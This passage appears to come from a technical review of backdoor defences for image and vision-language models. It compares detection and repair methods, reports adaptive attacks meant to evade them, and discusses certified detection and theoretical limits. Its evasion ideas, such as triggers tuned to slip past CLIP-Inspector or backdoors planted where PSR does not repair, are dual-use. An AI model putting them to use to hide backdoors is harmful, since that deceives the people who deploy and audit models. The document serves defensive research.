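| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse, DECREE | The target's mask looks ordinary, and the test clears the model |
| Triggered images have features separate from those of clean images | BTI-DBF, FeatureRE | The method recovers a poor substitute for the trigger, or the repair damages clean features |
| A few neurons carry the backdoor | Fine-Pruning, Channel-Lipschitz pruning, InverTune | The repair misses the backdoor or removes neurons the model needs |
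| The backdoored model is unusually sensitive to small changes | BAN, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, GARD, PSR | The search finds nothing unusual, or the repair changes the wrong parts |

Zhu and colleagues, who designed BI-BAU, tested what happens when the features of triggered and clean images are not separate. They used Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, two attacks that another group designed to mix those features. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after repair, and again after brief retraining with a few poisoned images.

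| Repair | Adap-Blend: after repair | After retraining | Adap-Patch: after repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 88.0% | – |
| BTI-DBF | 30.4% | 61.2% | 16.8% | 31.0% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 17.3% | 62.6% | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 5.5% | 72.9% | 31.9% | 53.9% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 54.7% | 72.5% | 28.4% | 45.6% |
| BI-BAU | 2.5% | 4.9% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

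Models repaired with the attacker's real trigger stayed at 0% ASR after the same retraining, so the returning backdoors were probably remnants that the other repairs had missed. Hiding the features also made the attacks less successful. Before repair, these two backdoors had ASRs 11 to 15 points lower than the other eight in the study, which were all above 99%.

Overlapping features also make it harder to trace a backdoor to a few neurons. On a model with the Refool backdoor, Channel-Lipschitz pruning cut CA from 91.25% to 24.28% and left the ASR at 100%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed the same backdoor almost completely but left the ASR of the Narcissus backdoor at 97.52%. A pruning rule can therefore work despite overlap, but a defender can't tell in advance which one will.

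A method that looks for abnormal sensitivity has to use the right kind of image change. Wang and colleagues, who designed GARD, also tried conventional adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist faint changes across the whole image. On a ResNet-50 encoder, adversarial training left an ASR of 54.03% for BadNets and 76.58% for dual-embedding BadCLIP, two attacks that use patches as triggers. GARD, which trains on patches, left 0.11% and 0.03%. The two methods also use different losses, so the patches may not explain the whole gap.

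### An attack on CLIP-Inspector

CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern that acts like the trigger without matching it exactly. Jindal and colleagues therefore modified prompt-tuning BadCLIP so that the model responds to the exact trigger but not to close copies of it.

This made the attack much weaker. Across ten datasets, the average ASR fell from 99.04% to 64.07% on the classes used in prompt tuning, and from 96.70% to 48.02% on other classes. The drop ranged from 7 points on aircraft types to 61 on pet breeds. The patterns that CLIP-Inspector recovered were also less effective, with an average ASR of 69.77%, compared with 95.28% for the ordinary attack.

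Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector detected eight of the ten models backdoored with the adapted attack, compared with nine for the ordinary attack. One miss was the satellite-image classifier, which the test had also missed under the ordinary attack. The other was a classifier of human actions, which they did not count as detected because the recovered pattern had an attack success rate of 30.96%, below their 50% minimum. However, the pattern for the texture classifier reached only 31.54%, so the same rule should exclude that model too, leaving seven detections.

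One attack, tried at one strength, can't establish their conclusion that any adaptation that makes detection harder must also harm the attack. The backdoors in the action and texture classifiers still had attack success rates of 65.80% and 63.04% on the classes used in tuning, and an attacker may well accept a trigger that works nearly two times in three.

Unlearning the recovered patterns cut the adapted attack's average attack success rate from 64.35% to 4.23%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But a defender would have had no reason to repair a model that had passed their test.

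### Attacks on the repairs

Wang and colleagues tested GARD against two attack strategies. In one, the attacker trains the backdoor to survive a simulated GARD repair. In the other, the attacker trains the model to resist the changes GARD uses to expose a backdoor. The last column shows the ASR after GARD was applied when the attacker ignored the defence.

| Backdoor | Attacker's strategy | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Ordinary attack after repair |
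|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | Survive a simulated repair | 99.58% | 0.01% | 0.82% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | Resist GARD's changes | 97.01% | 0.09% | 0.82% |
| BadVision | Survive a simulated repair | 99.84% | 0.76% | 0.63% |
| BadVision | Resist GARD's changes | 99.77% | 0.06% | 0.63% |

The repair lowered CA by at most about two points. These are good results for GARD, but in three of the four cases the adapted backdoor was easier to remove than the ordinary one. An attacker could always use the ordinary attack instead, so a useful adaptation should be at least as hard to remove. These three were not, and a better one might still succeed. The simulated repair also used only two weight updates at a time, whereas GARD's real repair uses over 3,000.

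The tests of PSR have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues tried three strategies on Qwen3-VL with four backdoors and measured how often the attacker's phrase appeared in captions after the repair.

| Backdoor | Ordinary attack | Resist PSR's disturbances | Keep the trigger working under them | Survive a simulated repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.90% | 0.00% | 2.08% | 0.00% |
| TrojVLM | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
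| WaNet | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.00% |
| Blended | 1.70% | 0.00% | 0.96% | 2.94% |

In nine of the twelve cases, the adapted backdoor was easier to remove than the ordinary one. There is still some reason to expect PSR to resist attacks on the projector, because PSR copies weights from the original model, which the attacker can't change. An attacker who knows this would do better to plant the backdoor in another part of the model, which PSR doesn't repair.

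To test BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues strengthened the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks by pulling the features of triggered images closer to those of the target class. The repair cut the ASRs from 81.40% to 2.30% and from 92.20% to 9.60%, and both were below 9% after retraining. However, CA fell from about 92% to 75% on both models, so the error rate on clean images roughly tripled. Zhu and colleagues call this loss moderate, but a defender willing to lose only a few points of CA would reject the repair. They also concede that attacks with greater overlap between triggered and target-class features may get past BI-BAU.

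### What an outside test would add

The designers tried one strategy against CLIP-Inspector, two against GARD, three against PSR and one against BI-BAU. They had little incentive to keep improving an attack that failed, whereas an outsider trying to break the defence would keep going.

InverTune did well in its own paper, but Wang and colleagues found that it could identify the wrong target, and so fail, when the trigger was spread over the whole image. They were promoting a competing method, so they had a reason to look for this failure. None of the work covered here reports a comparable attack on GARD by outside researchers.

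An outside tester should first show that the attack can beat a weakened version of the defence, for example one that trains for fewer steps. Otherwise, if the attack fails against the full defence, the reason may simply be that the attack is weak. The tester should also fix the defence's settings in advance, because BI-BAU's published results use different settings for different attacks. The worst result matters more than the average, since an attacker will choose whichever variant works best. The attacker should also be free to target what the defence does not cover, such as a label missing from CLIP-Inspector's list or a distortion unlike anything GARD trains on.

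### A detector with a guarantee

A mathematical guarantee covers every attack that meets a stated condition, including attacks that even a thorough adaptive test can leave out. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, present what they call the first certified backdoor detector.

CBD adds random noise to a clean image many times and records how often the classifier gives each answer. If a trigger is faint and still works under noise, some noisy copies of the clean image will be close enough to the triggered version to get the target label. This happens with images from every class, so the target becomes unusually common everywhere. CBD takes one image xₖ from each of K classes and computes the local dominant probability:

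$$
s=\max_t\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_t(x_k)
$$

where p_t(xₖ) is the share of noisy copies of image xₖ that the model assigns to class t. In an invented model with four classes, suppose the noise never changes the answer. Each class then averages 0.25, so s is 0.25. If a backdoor makes half the noisy copies from the other three classes go to the target, the target's average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or 0.625.

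To decide how large s must be to flag a model, the defender trains "shadow" models with the suspect model's architecture on the trusted set and computes s for each. Shadow models that are too inaccurate to replace the suspect model can still be used for comparison. With 100 shadow models and a 5% significance level, CBD flags a model if its s is higher than that of at least 95 of them. Shadow models trained on little data sometimes have very high values of s, so the defender may treat the m largest values as outliers. If m is 20, it is enough for the suspect model's s to be higher than that of 76 of the 100 shadow models.

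Let s* be the value that a model must exceed to be flagged. CBD is guaranteed to detect a backdoor if

$$
\Delta<\sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s^*)\big]
$$

Here Δ is the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the K images, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. π measures how well the trigger survives noise, and is the lowest share, across the K images, of an image's noisy triggered copies that still get the target label.

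When σ and s* are both 0.5, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.82 if the trigger survives noise 95% of the time. The limit falls to 0.26 if the trigger survives 70% of the time, and there is no guarantee for any trigger at 50% or less. Faint triggers that usually survive noise are therefore the easiest to certify.

Xiang and colleagues also prove a probabilistic bound on false alarms, because a detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor. The proof assumes that shadow models tend to have higher values of s than well-trained clean models. Discarding outliers extends the detection guarantee but weakens the false-alarm bound. In the example with 100 shadow models, the bound averages about 6% if the defender keeps all the values and 25% after discarding 20.

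The evaluation of CBD used random patterns with a size of at most 0.75 and an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. The third column gives the share of backdoored models that met the condition for guaranteed detection.

| Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Detection guaranteed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
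| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

A size of 0.75 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it equals changing every value by about 3.5 out of 255 in a 32 × 32 colour image, or by about 0.5 out of 255 in a 224 × 224 image, the usual input size for CLIP. Prompt-tuning BadCLIP's trigger can measure up to 6.1 on the same scale, and a 4 × 4 pixel patch that changes each colour value by half the range measures about 3.5. CBD may still detect such triggers, but the guarantees at the sizes tested don't cover them. Stronger noise would raise the limit only if the trigger still worked under that noise.

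The defender can't check the condition for a particular backdoor, because Δ and π depend on the unknown trigger. A negative result therefore rules out only triggers that meet the condition. An attacker can make the guarantee inapplicable by designing a trigger that works only in its exact form, as in the adaptive attack on CLIP-Inspector. Such a trigger would be less reliable on a printed sticker, because lighting and the camera alter it. The guarantee also doesn't cover models with several triggers or target classes.

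### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

Undetectable backdoors may still be removable. The defence in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) relies on known structure in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change, rather than on signs of tampering in the model.

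The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function f, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Suppose the inputs are lists of digits, with addition that wraps round from 9 to 0, and the suspect model g is wrong on a share ε of them. To get the answer for an input x, which may contain a trigger, the defender picks a random input r and computes

$$
g(x+r)-g(r)
$$

If the model's answers on x + r and r are both correct, the result is f(x). The defender never gives the model x itself, and each of the two inputs is completely random on its own, so the attacker controls neither and the trigger has no effect. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2ε. With an error rate of 1%, the result is therefore correct at least 98% of the time, and repeating the calculation with new random inputs makes an error even less likely.

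The paper proves that "local" methods can correct the answer to one input at a time when the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. It also proves that a "global" method can remove all backdoors from the model when the true answers are close to a function dominated by a few Fourier components, which are simple wave-like patterns. Both need only query access to the model.

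Neither result covers ordinary image classifiers, because the correct label for a photograph is not a linear function or a simple polynomial of its pixels. If a defender adds a random picture to a picture of a stop sign, no known rule gives the stop sign's label from the labels of the random picture and the sum. The last layer of a classifier is linear in its features, but those features come from earlier layers, which the attacker may have altered. GARD also repairs a model without identifying the trigger or its target, but only experiments support it.

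### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies which kinds of model a defender can protect. It defines a game that starts with an honest function f from a known class, such as decision trees of limited size. One input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces f with another function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives the trigger and one of the two functions, and must decide whether that function is the honest one or the altered one.

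The defender can label many random inputs with the function they received, learn from those labels to predict the correct answer for the trigger input, and compare that prediction with the function's answer. If ε is one in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that none of 1,000 random inputs has an altered answer. In that case the defender learns from unaltered labels, and the learned rule will probably be right about the trigger input because the trigger was also chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick one on which the learned rule fails.

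A defender with unlimited computing power can win if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A more flexible class has a larger d, so the defender can protect it only against rarer changes.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a defender with limited computing power. They prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class too. The reverse isn't true. Decision trees show how defence can be easier than learning. When the inputs are random strings of bits, a change that affects very few inputs has to sit deep in the tree, where inputs arrive only after many yes-or-no questions. The defender can follow the suspect input through the tree and reject it if the path is unusually long.

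If a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size. This obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient method can distinguish between two that behave identically. Large neural networks can represent very general computations, so the theory gives no reason to expect an efficient defence that works for all of them. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that backdoors from ordinary poisoning are hard to find.

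The positive results don't transfer easily to image models either. An image attacker chooses the trigger and can add it to many pictures, while the game uses one random input. The VC dimension of a network with millions of weights is very large, so learning its behaviour with a guarantee would take far more images than a small trusted set contains. A defender could still train a second network on the suspect model's outputs for clean images and compare the two on each new input. A disagreement would be a reason to examine that input, but the theorem doesn't establish how often a backdoor would cause one.
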